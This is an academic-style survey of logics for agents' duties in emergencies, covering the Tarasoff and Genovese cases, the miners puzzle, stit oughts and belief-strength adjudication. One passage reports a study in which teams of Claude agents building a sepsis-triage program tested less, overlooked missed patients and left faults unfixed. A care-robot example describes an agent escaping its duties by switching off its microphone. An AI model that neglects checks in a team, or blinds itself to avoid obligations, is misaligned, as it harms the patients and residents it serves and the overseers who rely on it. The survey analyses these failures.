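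Pacuit and colleagues mention one repair, a more ambitious analysis that starts with a larger set of histories and then uses the assumption of ethicality to cut it down. This would also rule out Uma's hunch, provided that Sam's being well is the more plausible case, because she would then have a default obligation to leave him alone. Olde Loohuis (2009), in *Obligations in a Responsible World*, develops a similar idea by defining obligations on the assumption that agents are responsible. She adapts John Horty's logic of agency to this idea, which she remarks is not easy to fit into the framework of Pacuit and colleagues.

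### Blame for not warning

Ann and Rebecca both have a duty to inform someone else who can act. The best-known legal case about such a duty began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff. He had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he intended to murder her. The psychiatrist informed the campus police, but nobody warned her parents, who later sued the university.

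*Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) uses the Tarasoff case to define blame formally. Group C is to blame for an outcome, by way of group D, if the outcome happened and C knew how D could have prevented it. In the paper's simplified model, Tatiana's parents can take her away in either October or November. Only one of these choices would save her, and the parents are not to blame because they do not know which. The university is to blame because it knows that the danger is greatest in October, and therefore knows how the parents could save her.

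Naumov and Tao start from a harm that has occurred, while Pacuit and colleagues start from values. If Rebecca keeps quiet and Uma happens to choose the other drug, the patient survives and nobody is to blame under Naumov and Tao's formula, although Rebecca breached a knowledge-based obligation. The formula also has no term for messages, so the university would be to blame even if nobody there could reach the parents. Naumov and Tao's system is technically more finished, since they prove its axioms sound and complete, whereas Pacuit and colleagues left a complete set of axioms for later work.

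### Why a default obligation can vanish

An agent cannot lose a knowledge-based obligation just by learning more about the current situation. The obligation requires the act to be good in every history that the agent cannot rule out. Learning only removes histories from that set, so the act remains good in all the others. The obligation can still end when the situation changes, for example when Uma treats Sam.

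The allergy case needs a different kind of duty, because Uma starts with a duty to give one drug and loses it when Rebecca speaks. In a simplified version, Uma considers three situations possible. The usual drug is better in two of them, where the patient has no allergy, but the alternative is better in the third, where he is allergic. She therefore has no knowledge-based obligation to give the usual drug. But nested spheres represent how plausible histories are, and because the allergy is unusual, histories that contain it lie outside the innermost sphere. An agent's justified beliefs depend on the smallest sphere that contains at least one history compatible with what the agent has observed.

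For Uma, that sphere at first contains only the two situations without an allergy. She justifiably believes that giving the usual drug is good, which makes it her default obligation. Rebecca's message rules out everything in that sphere, so Uma has to move to a larger one. The only histories there that are compatible with her information are those with the allergy, and in all of them the alternative drug is better. The duty can reverse completely because the new set of histories shares no members with the old one.

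Every knowledge-based obligation is also a default obligation, but a default obligation can rest on a mistake. For example, a care robot that mistakes the sound of a dropped box for an emergency has a default obligation to call for help, but it loses that obligation if the resident shouts that she is fine.

### The Genovese murder

Pacuit and colleagues apply default obligation to the murder of Kitty Genovese, whom Winston Moseley stabbed to death near her home in Queens, New York, in March 1964. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched for half an hour and that none had called the police during the attack. The story became a standard example of public indifference.

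Pacuit and colleagues offer another explanation: no individual neighbour had even a default obligation to call the police. All the neighbours knew that the best histories were ones in which somebody called, but in some of those histories the caller was somebody else. Pacuit and colleagues quote Mrs Koshkin, who stopped her husband from calling because "there must have been 30 calls already". They make the same point about a drowning boy. A man alone on a beach assumes that he is the only one who can help, so he has a duty to do so. Among 50 people he no longer has that duty, because some of the others may be better swimmers, perhaps including the boy's friends.

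The newspaper story was wrong. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (Manning, Levine and Collins, 2007) examined the trial transcripts and other legal documents and found no evidence that there were 38 eyewitnesses, that anyone watched throughout, or that the neighbours did nothing. Three eyewitnesses testified at the trial, and none reported seeing the stabbing. One saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Another shouted and drove Moseley off. Genovese then got up and walked round the corner, and the second attack took place in a stairwell none of the trial witnesses could see. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, later swore that his father had called the police after the first attack. The newspaper's later account, which Poynter (2016) quotes, adds that many neighbours thought they had heard lovers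 or drunks quarrelling, and that two people called the police afterwards.

So most of the neighbours were probably more like Uma before Ann's message than like the people on the crowded beach. In the histories they found most plausible, there was a quarrel but no stabbing, or the attacker had gone and the woman had walked home. They had no default obligation because they did not believe there was an emergency, and we can explain this without referring to the number of neighbours.

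Neither the argument about numbers nor the psychology depends on the murder. Manning and colleagues point out that the experiments inspired by the story remain sound, and that people in them were less likely to help when others were present. But the experiments concern what people do, not whether each of them has a duty, so the argument of Pacuit and colleagues has to be justified separately.

### Can everyone leave it to someone else?

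Suppose two neighbours know there is an attack and that nobody has called yet. One call is enough, and either neighbour could make it. In some best continuations the first neighbour calls, and in others the second does. Calling is therefore not good in the defined sense for either of them, so neither has a duty to call. Each is permitted to leave the call to the other, and nobody calls if both do so.

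Pacuit and colleagues say that the neighbours had an obligation as a group. Somebody calls in every best continuation, but G applies only to a single agent's act, so their language cannot express this obligation. Horty's logic compares acts across everything that other agents might do, so it would require both neighbours to call, as long as a second call does no harm.

The definition also has trouble with an example that Pacuit and colleagues use as a contrast. A mother leaves a waiting room and her child starts to cry. Pacuit and colleagues expect a woman in the room to notice that nobody is comforting the child and take responsibility, because everyone can see that the child still needs comforting. Despite this shared knowledge, she has no duty under the definition, since somebody else comforts the child in some of the best continuations.

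Their models assume, for simplicity, that only one agent can act at each moment, and this solves the problem. If delay makes a history worse, then in every best continuation the first neighbour calls as soon as it is her turn, because the second neighbour would have to wait for the next moment. She therefore has a duty to call if she knows that nobody has called already. Her duty then depends on what she knows about past calls, which is what Mrs Koshkin was talking about. If Mrs Koshkin was justified in thinking that 30 people had called, another call would have added nothing, and her husband had no default obligation to make one. In the waiting room, everyone can hear that nobody has comforted the child, so whoever can act first has the duty.

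The same reasoning sensibly implies that a weak swimmer on the crowded beach has no duty to go in if a lifeguard would set off a moment later and still reach the boy sooner. But real bystanders can all act at once, and then the rule about turns doesn't settle who should act. They need some other arrangement, such as a rota or a lifeguard on duty. Parikh calls such arrangements "social software".

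Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, reach the opposite conclusion about a group that does nothing. They define an agent as responsible for an outcome if at some point it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. If 38 neighbours take turns to call for help or pass, and all of them pass, each is responsible because each could have called. Naumov and Tao say that a procedure allows diffusion of responsibility if more than one agent can be responsible for the same outcome.

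Naumov and Tao prove that, when agents act in turn and see all earlier acts, a procedure can avoid diffusion only if it always reaches a point where one agent can choose freely between all the possible outcomes. With two agents, one must have this power from the start. The theorem does not cover simultaneous choices, and they note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without giving anyone this power.

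### Can an agent escape its duties by not looking?

Suppose the care robot switches off its microphone at 9:55 and the resident collapses at 9:59. The robot hears nothing, so at 10:00 it has neither a knowledge-based nor a default obligation to call. Pacuit and colleagues prove the general form of this result in the model of Uma and Sam, where Uma has no knowledge-based obligation to treat Sam if she does not know that he is ill.

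The logic does not give the robot a duty to keep listening before the emergency. Suppose the robot knows at 9:55 that the resident is well, and listening uses a little electricity. In the best continuation, she stays well and the robot saves the electricity. It is therefore good for the robot to stop listening, and because the robot knows this, it has a knowledge-based obligation to stop. Even if listening used no electricity, some of the best continuations would not include it, so the robot would still have no duty to listen.

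Judging an act separately in each history deals well with uncertainty about what has already happened. But luck causes a problem again when Pacuit and colleagues pick the best continuations, because they choose the most fortunate future as well as the best act, and precautions are pointless in that future.

The hospital case has a similar problem even when the emergency has already begun. Suppose Mary may be having a heart attack, staff can treat her only after checking on her, and checking takes a little staff time. Checking is good if she is having an attack, and not checking is good if she is well. The staff cannot tell which, so they have no knowledge-based obligation to check. If she is more likely to be well, they even have a default obligation not to. By ordinary judgement, they should check because a death is much worse than a wasted minute, but this logic uses only the order of the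 values, not the size of the difference between them.

Pacuit and colleagues hold that the hospital must be aware of Mary's condition at all times and cannot use ignorance as an excuse. They leave the case out of their formal treatment because a hospital cannot assume that all its staff share its values and has to use rewards and punishments. This is a real difficulty, but their formal treatment would lack a duty to check even if everyone had the same values.

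It seems better to treat the hospital's duty as one about the protocol. The hospital must arrange its procedures so that, in every history that can happen, staff know that treatment is good whenever it is good: G(treat) → K_Uma G(treat). The duty has to be conditional because, if the hospital had to ensure K_Uma G(treat) itself at every moment, as the formula in the table requires, it would need a constant supply of patients in need of treatment. This is a version of Åqvist's puzzle about the bank guard. For the care robot, the corresponding duty falls on its designers, who must ensure that it cannot switch off its microphone while it is responsible for her.

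The California Supreme Court closed the same gap in its 1976 Tarasoff ruling, which applies to a therapist who determines that a patient is dangerous or who "pursuant to the standards of his profession should determine" it. A therapist therefore cannot avoid the duty by failing to recognize the danger. Naumov and Tao quote this wording, but their formula requires actual knowledge, so it covers only therapists who determine that the patient is dangerous.

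Agents that do not look are also a practical problem in teams of AI systems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. With the two least capable models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points.

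The teams tested the complete program less often, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although Srinivasan and colleagues caution that this share is not a causal estimate. On a second task, recommending news articles, the share was 16% and not statistically significant.

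Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the team and to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file. This resembles Naumov and Tao's theorem about giving one agent the decision, but Srinivasan and colleagues say the theorem does not predict their result. The theorem concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented, while their experiment measured whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. In many team runs, no agent noticed that the program was missing patients. Under Pacuit and colleagues' account, agents that did not know of the fault had no knowledge-based obligation to fix it.

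## What ought an agent to do when its belief may be false?

An agent in an emergency seldom knows which act is best, so duties that depend on knowing this seldom arise. The standard test case is the miners puzzle, which Derek Parfit put forward in an unpublished 1988 paper. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers do not know which, and they have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten survive. If they block the other, all the water goes to the miners and kills them. If they block neither, both shafts partly flood and one miner dies.

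It seems clear that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. It also seems that they ought to block A if the miners are in A, and B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one of the two, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made this puzzle well known in 2010. According to the survey in Sun and Baniasadi's *STIT based deontic logics for the miners puzzle*, Kolodny and MacFarlane respond by giving up modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". In *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), Ramírez Abarca argues instead that the puzzle comes from confusing different senses of "ought", and defines those senses in stit logic.

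### Acts as sets of histories

"Stit" is short for "sees to it that". A stit logic represents time as a tree of moments, with one past and a branching future. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's available acts divide the histories that pass through that moment into separate sets, one for each act. By acting, the agent narrows the future to one of these sets, and other agents and chance determine which history in the set comes about. The agent sees to it that φ if φ holds in every history in the set. The care robot can therefore see to it that it dials for an ambulance, but not that one arrives.

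John Horty added values to this picture in 2001. Each history has a number for how good it is overall, and acts inherit a ranking from the histories they contain:

- A state is one combination of choices by all the other agents at that moment.
- Act L′ is at least as good as act L in a state if no history that L allows there is worth more than any history that L′ allows there.
- L′ dominates L if it is at least as good in every state and L is not at least as good as L′ in every state.
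- An act is optimal if no other act dominates it.
- When there are finitely many acts, the agent *objectively ought* to see to it that φ if φ holds in every history of every optimal act.

States matter because agents often act at the same time. Ramírez Abarca gives the example of two gamblers who each choose heads or tails. If the first chooses heads, the house pays 10 or 5, depending on the other's choice. If he chooses tails, it pays 9 or 4. Heads dominates because it pays one more than tails whatever the other gambler does, even though the lower payoff for heads (5) is less than the higher payoff for tails (9).

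Dominance also fixes the fault in the rule based only on the best world. That rule required an agent to stake five dollars for a chance of winning five more. Under dominance, the agent has no duty to bet, because betting leaves it with 10 or 0 dollars and not betting leaves it with 5, so neither act dominates the other.

The logic also has the odd implication that an agent objectively ought to see to any settled fact, because such a fact holds in every history of every act. Once the resident has collapsed, for example, the robot "ought to see to it that she has collapsed", which resembles Åqvist's puzzle about the bank guard. This duty is harmless because it rules out no act. Counting only outcomes that are still open would remove it.

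In the miners case, what the rescuers objectively ought to do depends on how we draw the tree. Ramírez Abarca uses two moments, one for each shaft, because the miners have already gone in. At the moment where the miners are in A, blocking A is worth 10, blocking neither is worth 9 and blocking B is worth 0. Blocking A is the only optimal act, so the rescuers objectively ought to do it. Sun and Baniasadi put both locations at a single moment. Blocking A is then worth 10 or 0, blocking B is worth 0 or 10, and blocking neither is worth 9 either way. No act dominates another, so all three are optimal and the rescuers have no duty to choose a particular one.

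In the single-moment tree, the miners' location is still open, whereas in the story it is already settled and the rescuers don't know it. The two-moment tree fits the story better, and on that tree the rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft the miners are in.

### Bets on a hidden coin

Horty showed in 2019 that simply adding a knowledge operator to this logic gives the wrong results. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) retell his three puzzles in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. In each, somebody puts a coin on a table and hides it, and a player can bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in the payment for abstaining.

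| Payment for abstaining | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | To bet, and the player knows it | No duty to bet or to abstain |
| €10 | No duty to abstain | To abstain |
| Nothing | To win, and the player knows it | To bet, but not to win |

When abstaining pays €5, betting on heads is best if the coin shows heads, and betting on tails is best if it shows tails. The player therefore ought to bet in either case, and he knows this, although any bet he makes may lose. When abstaining pays €10, he surely ought to abstain, since that pays as much as a correct bet without the risk. But if the coin shows heads, betting on heads is also optimal, so he has no objective duty to abstain. When abstaining pays nothing, he knows that he ought to win but doesn't know which bet will win. The miners puzzle has the same structure as the €5 version, with nine miners in place of €5, so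 the rescuers know that they objectively ought to block a shaft.

Horty's solution is to rank types of act, which Horty and Pacuit (2017) had added to stit logic in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*. Betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are two different sets of histories, but they are acts of the same type. One type is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot rule out.

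Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, obtain the same results without action types. In their models, the player does not know which way up the coin is but does know which bet he is making. Each act then has a counterpart at every moment he cannot rule out. The counterpart consists of the histories at that moment that he cannot tell apart from those of the act. An act subjectively dominates another if its counterparts are at least as good as the other's at all of these moments and the reverse is not true. The agent *subjectively ought* to see to it that φ if every undominated act guarantees φ at all of these moments. The models also require that moments an agent cannot tell apart offer it the same acts, and that the agent cannot know what others are choosing at the same time.

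The table's last row follows Ramírez Abarca's working. The 2019 paper lists abstaining as optimal there too, but abstaining doesn't meet the paper's own definition of optimal, because a bet on heads pays €10 or nothing while abstaining always pays nothing. The paper still correctly concludes that the player has no subjective duty to win.

The argument about action types is mostly about how simple the logic can be. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that Horty needs a second operator because his knowledge operator cannot express that an agent knows which act it is performing. They also object that nobody has found a finite list of axioms for his system. But Ramírez Abarca also proves that any of Horty's models with finitely many acts can be converted into a model without action types in which the corresponding formulas hold, as long as the ranking of acts ignores what other agents might do.

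The subjective ought improves the analysis of the miners case but does not solve it. Blocking shaft A saves all ten miners if they are in A and none if they are in B. Blocking B does the reverse, and blocking neither saves nine in both cases. No act does at least as well as another in both cases, so all three are optimal, and the rescuers have no duty either to gamble or to avoid gambling. Dominance compares acts only within each case and uses only the order of the values, so it would give the same result if leaving both shafts open saved one miner instead of nine.

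### Adding the odds

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a probability function for each agent, which represents how likely the agent thinks each history is. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of all histories in the act and its counterparts, each weighted by its probability given that the agent performs the act. An agent *doxastically ought* to see to it that φ if φ holds throughout every act with the highest expected value and throughout all counterparts of those acts.

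If *p* is the probability that the miners are in A, the expected numbers saved are:

- Block A: 10*p*
- Block B: 10(1 − *p*)
- Block neither: 9

At even odds, the expected values of blocking A, blocking B and blocking neither are 5, 5 and 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. Blocking A has an expected value of 10*p*, which is the highest of the three only when *p* exceeds 0.9. At exactly 0.9, blocking A and blocking neither are tied, and the rescuers' only duty is not to block B, which both options guarantee. In Ramírez Abarca's example, the rescuers think they hear voices from A and set *p* at 0.91. The expected values are then 9.1, 0.9 and 9, so they ought to block A.

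A doxastic duty always concerns something the agent can knowingly do. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the rescuers ought to save nine of them, because leaving both shafts open is certain to do so. If the probability that the miners are in A is 0.91, the rescuers ought to block A, but they have no duty to save anyone, because blocking A may save nobody.

In 2001, Horty considered an ought based on expected value but rejected it because probabilities are often unavailable or meaningless. Ramírez Abarca replies that this is no obstacle if the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. This makes the definition usable, but the duty is then only as sensible as those degrees of belief.

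The rescuers' duty depends on the values assigned to the outcomes as much as on the probabilities. If the probability that the miners are in A is 0.91, blocking A carries a 9% risk of killing all ten and saves only 0.1 more lives on average. Blocking A is still a duty if every life counts equally, but the logic also allows other values. If losing all ten miners has a value of −10 instead of 0, blocking A becomes a duty only above 0.95.

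The figures 5, 5 and 9 also depend on the assumption that the rescuers' choice is not evidence of where the miners are. The definition does not require this, since it uses probabilities *given the act*. Suppose a rescuer has no idea where the miners are but believes that whichever shaft she blocks has a 95% chance of being the right one. Blocking either shaft then has an expected value of 9.5, so she ought to block one of them. To get the usual answer, one has to add the condition that an agent's act is not evidence about facts that are already settled.

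### The other rules on the same case

Sun and Baniasadi avoid probabilities by ranking acts by their worst outcomes. Leaving both shafts open saves nine miners at worst, while blocking either shaft saves none at worst, so the rescuers ought to leave both open. Assuming the miners are in A, the worst outcome of blocking A is that all ten survive, so "if they are in A, block A" is true as a conditional obligation, and so is its counterpart for B. In this logic, a duty that holds under each of two conditions need not hold when we know only that one of the conditions is met, so the two conditional obligations do not contradict the duty to leave both shafts open.

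This works well at even odds, but it requires the rescuers to leave both shafts open whatever the odds, even if the miners are 99% likely to be in shaft A. Sun and Baniasadi accept that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are more plausibly there, and they add a plausibility operator that restricts the comparison to the most plausible worlds. But if "more plausible" means only "more likely than not", the duty changes at too low a probability. If the miners are 60% likely to be in A, blocking it saves six on average, while leaving both shafts open is certain to save nine.

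An agent has a knowledge-based obligation to perform an act only if it knows that the act is good. The rescuers have no such obligation, because blocking a shaft is good only if the miners are in it, and the rescuers don't know which shaft that is. They do know that leaving both shafts open is not good, because the best continuation always includes blocking the right one. If leaving them open counts as an act, the framework even forbids it, although it is the sensible thing to do. A default obligation requires only justified belief. If the miners are in shaft A in every history in the innermost sphere of plausibility, the rescuers have a default obligation to block A, however many miners would die if they were actually in B.

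| Kind of ought | Even odds, miners in A | 91% for A, miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Block A | Block B |
| Subjective | No duty to choose any one act | No duty to choose any one act |
| Worst outcome | Block neither | Block neither |
| Doxastic | Block neither | Block A |
| Knowledge-based | No duty | No duty |
| Default | No duty | Block A, if the rescuers take only A seriously |

Of these definitions, only the doxastic ought both gives the answer most people would give at even odds and changes at a sensible point as the evidence builds, because only it uses the size of the values. For the same reason, provided that the staff expect to treat Mary if they find her ill, it can give the hospital a duty to check on her, which knowledge-based obligation could not.

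### The false alarm

Suppose the thud makes the care robot 95% sure that the resident has collapsed, but she has only dropped a box. Under the earlier values, calling is worth 1 whether or not she has collapsed, and not calling is worth 2 if she is well and 0 if she has collapsed.

Objectively, the robot ought not to call, because she has not collapsed, and in that case not calling is worth 2 and calling is worth 1. Subjectively, it has no duty either way, because calling is better if she has collapsed and worse if she has not. Doxastically, it ought to call, because it believes the probability that she has not collapsed is only 0.05. Not calling therefore has an expected value of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, while calling has an expected value of 1.

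With these values, the robot ought to call whenever a collapse is more likely than not. But the values only rank the outcomes, and the real stakes are less even. If missing a collapse is 99 times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the robot ought to call whenever the probability of a collapse is above 1%. It then has a duty to call even when it thinks she is probably fine. In the 2021 logic, an agent believes only what it assigns probability 1, so most doxastic duties to call arise without any belief in an emergency. In DCEC, by contrast, the robot forms an intention to call only if it believes that she has collapsed. The worst-outcome rule errs in the opposite direction, giving the robot a duty to call almost all the time, because it can hardly ever rule out a collapse in the next room.

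In the false alarm, the robot objectively ought not to call and doxastically ought to call. The objective and subjective oughts cannot conflict in this way. If one act subjectively dominates another, it does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot rule out, and the actual moment is one of these. At least one act is therefore optimal in both senses, and that act cannot guarantee both a call and no call. An ought based on expected value can conflict with the objective ought, because an act with excellent odds can still turn out to be the worst one.

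The doxastic and subjective oughts can also conflict. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a doctor who subjectively ought to give a drug but doxastically ought not to. This can happen only if her probabilities depend on what she does. Otherwise, an act that does at least as well in every case also has at least as high an expected value.

If the resident then shouts that she is fine, the robot must revise its belief. In DCEC, learning that it was wrong left the robot believing everything. The 2021 logic avoids this by taking conditional probabilities as basic, so an agent can learn even something it had given probability 0. The logic can express what the robot would believe after the shout, but not what it then ought to do. Conditional doxastic oughts would express that, but Ramírez Abarca and Broersen leave them for later work.

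### Did the robot do what it ought, or was it only blameless?

The main example in the 2021 paper comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless he has an empty stomach. His chart is wrong about when he last ate. The anaesthetist relies on it, gives the anaesthetic, and he dies. In the model, a safe anaesthetic is worth 1, a fatal one −1 and withholding it 0, and she is 90% sure that he has not eaten. Giving it therefore has an expected value of 0.8, so she doxastically ought to give it, although objectively she ought to withhold it. (The value of −1 for a death seems far too mild. At −10, the expected value would be −0.1, and she ought to withhold it.)

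Ramírez Abarca and Broersen write that she is justified in thinking that she ought to have given the anaesthetic, and also that her beliefs are a reason to excuse her. These are different defences. If she did what she ought, there is nothing to excuse, because an excuse is for someone who did something wrong but is not to blame for it. The same question arises about whether the robot that called about a dropped box did what it ought or did something wrong but is excused.

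One argument that the robot did what it ought to do is that an agent should be able to act on its duties. At 10:00, the robot cannot follow the rule "call if and only if she has collapsed", but it can follow the rule "call if a collapse is likely enough". A defender of the objective ought can accept this and treat the second rule as good advice for carrying out duties that depend on the facts.

The miners case makes this reply harder to defend. Rescuers who leave both shafts open know that they are not doing what is best given the facts. If the objective ought is the only one, they are knowingly breaching a duty. We might excuse them because they do not know how to fulfil it, which is Ramírez Abarca's general view of duties that an agent lacks the knowledge to carry out. But rescuers who block shaft A on a coin toss lack the same knowledge and would have the same excuse, even though leaving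 both shafts open is the right decision and tossing a coin is reckless. We cannot explain this difference with only objective duties and excuses for ignorance.

On the other side, suppose the resident's daughter sees the box fall and tells the robot, "You ought not to call." She seems to be right even before the robot believes her. If the robot's duties depended only on its own probabilities, her statement would be false when she made it. Similarly, an agent that stops to check the facts usually takes itself to be finding out what it ought to do, rather than creating a new duty. A defender of belief-based duty can answer that the daughter is giving advice based on better information, and that the robot's duty changes when it receives that information. This answer is coherent, but it concedes that there is a second sense of "ought", in which the daughter was right all along.

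A more serious problem is that the doxastic ought accepts whatever probabilities the agent has. A robot with a badly calibrated microphone might be 95% sure of a collapse every time a floorboard creaks, and it would then have a duty to call every time. It seems wrong to say that this robot does what it ought. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe the anaesthetist's false belief as justified, but their formulas don't distinguish a justified probability from an unjustified one. Using the probabilities that the robot's evidence supports, instead of the ones it happens to have, would meet the objection. The robot would then have no duty to call about a creak, although it might still be blameless for calling if nobody could have expected it to detect the fault.

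It therefore seems best to keep both oughts. The robot that heard a real thud made the right decision given its evidence but did the wrong thing given the facts. The stit language can express in one formula that the robot objectively ought not to call, doxastically ought to call, and sees to it that it calls. The other logics express less. DCEC derives the robot's intention but does not settle whether the call fulfilled or breached a duty. The framework for knowledge-based obligation can express that the robot has a default obligation to call and that calling is not in fact good, but it has no separate fact-based duty for the call to breach.

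To grade blame, Ramírez Abarca also considers which duties an agent breached and whether it did so knowingly and intentionally. Breaching both an objective and a subjective duty is worst, followed by breaching only a subjective duty, then only an objective one. Under this scheme, rescuers who sensibly leave both shafts open still receive some blame for not blocking one, although Ramírez Abarca adds that they can be excused. The robot would also receive some blame for its call. With the doxastic ought added, rescuers who hear voices, block shaft A at 91% confidence and kill all ten miners are less blameworthy than they would be if they had no doxastic duty to block it. They still receive some blame, and the reduction is the same whether they listened carefully at the shaft or imagined the voices.

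## What should the agent do when its evidence of the emergency conflicts?

The doxastic ought needs probabilities, which a care robot may not have. Its only evidence may be a thud, a camera image of an empty room and a message from a neighbour who thinks the resident is out. The Rensselaer group therefore extended DCEC with a short scale for the strength of beliefs.

*Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) gives an example from driving. Your light turns green, but a car on your left accelerates towards a light that has just turned red. You could work out how often such drivers run the light, but nobody does. You judge it highly likely that the car will not stop, so you wait even though you have right of way.

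### Strengths instead of probabilities

The first version of the scale is in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*. It comes from Roderick Chisholm, who also devised the puzzle about Jones and his neighbours. An agent can believe a statement, believe its negation, or withhold judgement, and the strength of a belief depends on which of these is more reasonable:

1. Acceptable: withholding judgement is not more reasonable than believing.
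2. Some presumption in favour: believing the statement is more reasonable than believing its negation.
3. Beyond reasonable doubt: believing is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
4. Evident: the belief is beyond reasonable doubt, and only certainties are more reasonable.
5. Certain: the belief is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable.

Chisholm never defined "more reasonable", so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supply a definition that a machine could use. If two statements both have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable. Otherwise, if the agent can prove both, the one that is easier to prove is more reasonable. If the agent cannot prove both, the one that requires the smaller change to what the agent already accepts is more reasonable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave open how to measure the difficulty of a proof or the size of a change.

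In their example, a detective knows that the owner of a gun committed a murder with it, and that Alice owned the gun some time earlier. The detective can conclude that Alice is the murderer by assuming only that she kept the gun. Concluding that it was Bob requires assuming that the gun changed owners, for example through a sale. The first assumption is simpler, so there is some presumption that Alice did it. If the detective is certain that she kept the gun, her guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

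A conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise. If the care robot is certain that it heard a thud, and believes beyond reasonable doubt that such a thud means a collapse, then it believes beyond reasonable doubt that the resident has collapsed. This rule is easy to compute, but it does not account for doubt accumulating over several steps. In a chain of ten inferences that each have an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%, yet the rule gives the last conclusion the same strength as the first. The rule also makes a belief no stronger when a second independent witness supports it.

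The 2017 system also has a rule that stops an agent from combining beliefs more than two levels apart in strength. The rule is meant to solve the lottery paradox, in which an agent is certain that one of a trillion tickets will win but also believes of each ticket that it will lose. The agent concludes from these beliefs about individual tickets that no ticket will win. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assign strength 5 to the belief that one ticket will win and strength 2 to the belief that none will, so the agent cannot combine them and derive a contradiction.

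This does not work, because they also prove that any belief held at one strength is held at every lower strength. An agent that is certain there is a winner therefore believes at strength 4 that there is a winner. Strength 4 is only two levels above 2, so the agent can combine the two beliefs, and it then believes every proposition at strength 2.

In 2024, Bringsjord and colleagues replaced the limit with a check that the premises of each inference are consistent with one another. Their scale has eleven levels, from 5 (certain) through 0 (counterbalanced) to −5 (certainly not). Levels 1 to 4 mean "more likely than not", "likely", "overwhelmingly likely" and "evident", respectively. They assign strength 1 to what another agent tells the robot, 4 to what the robot perceives, and 5 only to mathematics.

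The consistency check prevents an agent from inferring everything from a contradiction in one step, but not in two. Suppose a neighbour tells the robot that the resident has collapsed, and the robot then sees her walking about. It believes at strength 1 that she has collapsed and at strength 4 that she has not. From the first belief, it can infer that she has collapsed or the house is on fire. From that conclusion and the second belief, it can infer that the house is on fire. The premises of each step are consistent, so the check allows both steps, and the robot now believes at strength 1 that the house is on fire. To avoid this, the robot has to give up the weaker belief and everything it inferred from that belief before it reasons further. The group uses the term "adjudication" for choosing which belief to give up.

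### Four reports on one building

*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) gives the main example of adjudication. A NATO squad hears that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. Civilians may also be inside. Two drones and a soldier with wall-penetrating radar examine the building and report to an adjudicator, which must advise whether the squad may destroy the hospital.

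The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with bad effects only if the act is not forbidden in itself, its net benefit exceeds a threshold γ, and the agent intends the good effects but not the bad ones and does not use the bad ones as a means to the good ones. Only the net benefit condition is in dispute. An attack on a building that contains terrorists and no civilians has a benefit of γ. Read literally, even this attack fails the condition, because the benefit must be greater than γ. If there are no terrorists, the benefit is zero, and any civilians inside count against the attack.

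| Time | Latest report | Strength of the belief that the benefit is too small |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | 3 |
| t2 | The low-altitude drone, which has a bug, reports that someone is both inside and not inside | 2 |
| t3 | The radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | 1 |
| t4 | The low-altitude drone, now repaired, sees that the men are civilians and the "weapon" is a car engine | 3 |

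The adjudicator treats the contradictory report at t2 as withholding judgement. At t4 it concludes that the strike does not meet the doctrine's conditions, so the squad may not destroy the building.

The strengths in the table follow from the 2017 order of levels and a simple count of agents, not from the 2021 definitions. Strength 1 requires one believer, strength 2 requires more believers than disbelievers, and strength 3 also requires more believers than agents withholding judgement. At t2, one drone believes that the benefit is too small and one withholds judgement, which gives strength 2. At t3, the radar disagrees, which reduces the strength to 1. At t4, the repaired drone switches from withholding to believing, which gives two believers, one disbeliever and strength 3. The 2021 definitions reverse the order of levels 2 and 3, and they count believing as at least as reasonable as disbelieving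 if, for every agent that disbelieves, some agent believes. A single believer meets this test against any number of disbelievers, so the strength would never fall below 3.

On this count, the evidence at t3 is tied, because the belief that the benefit is large enough also has strength 1. If the squad had to decide then, the doctrine would rule out the strike, since it allows one only if the benefit is large enough. If the robot's evidence about a collapsed resident were tied in the same way, it should call an ambulance. Somebody has to decide in advance how to treat a tie, based on which mistake would be worse.

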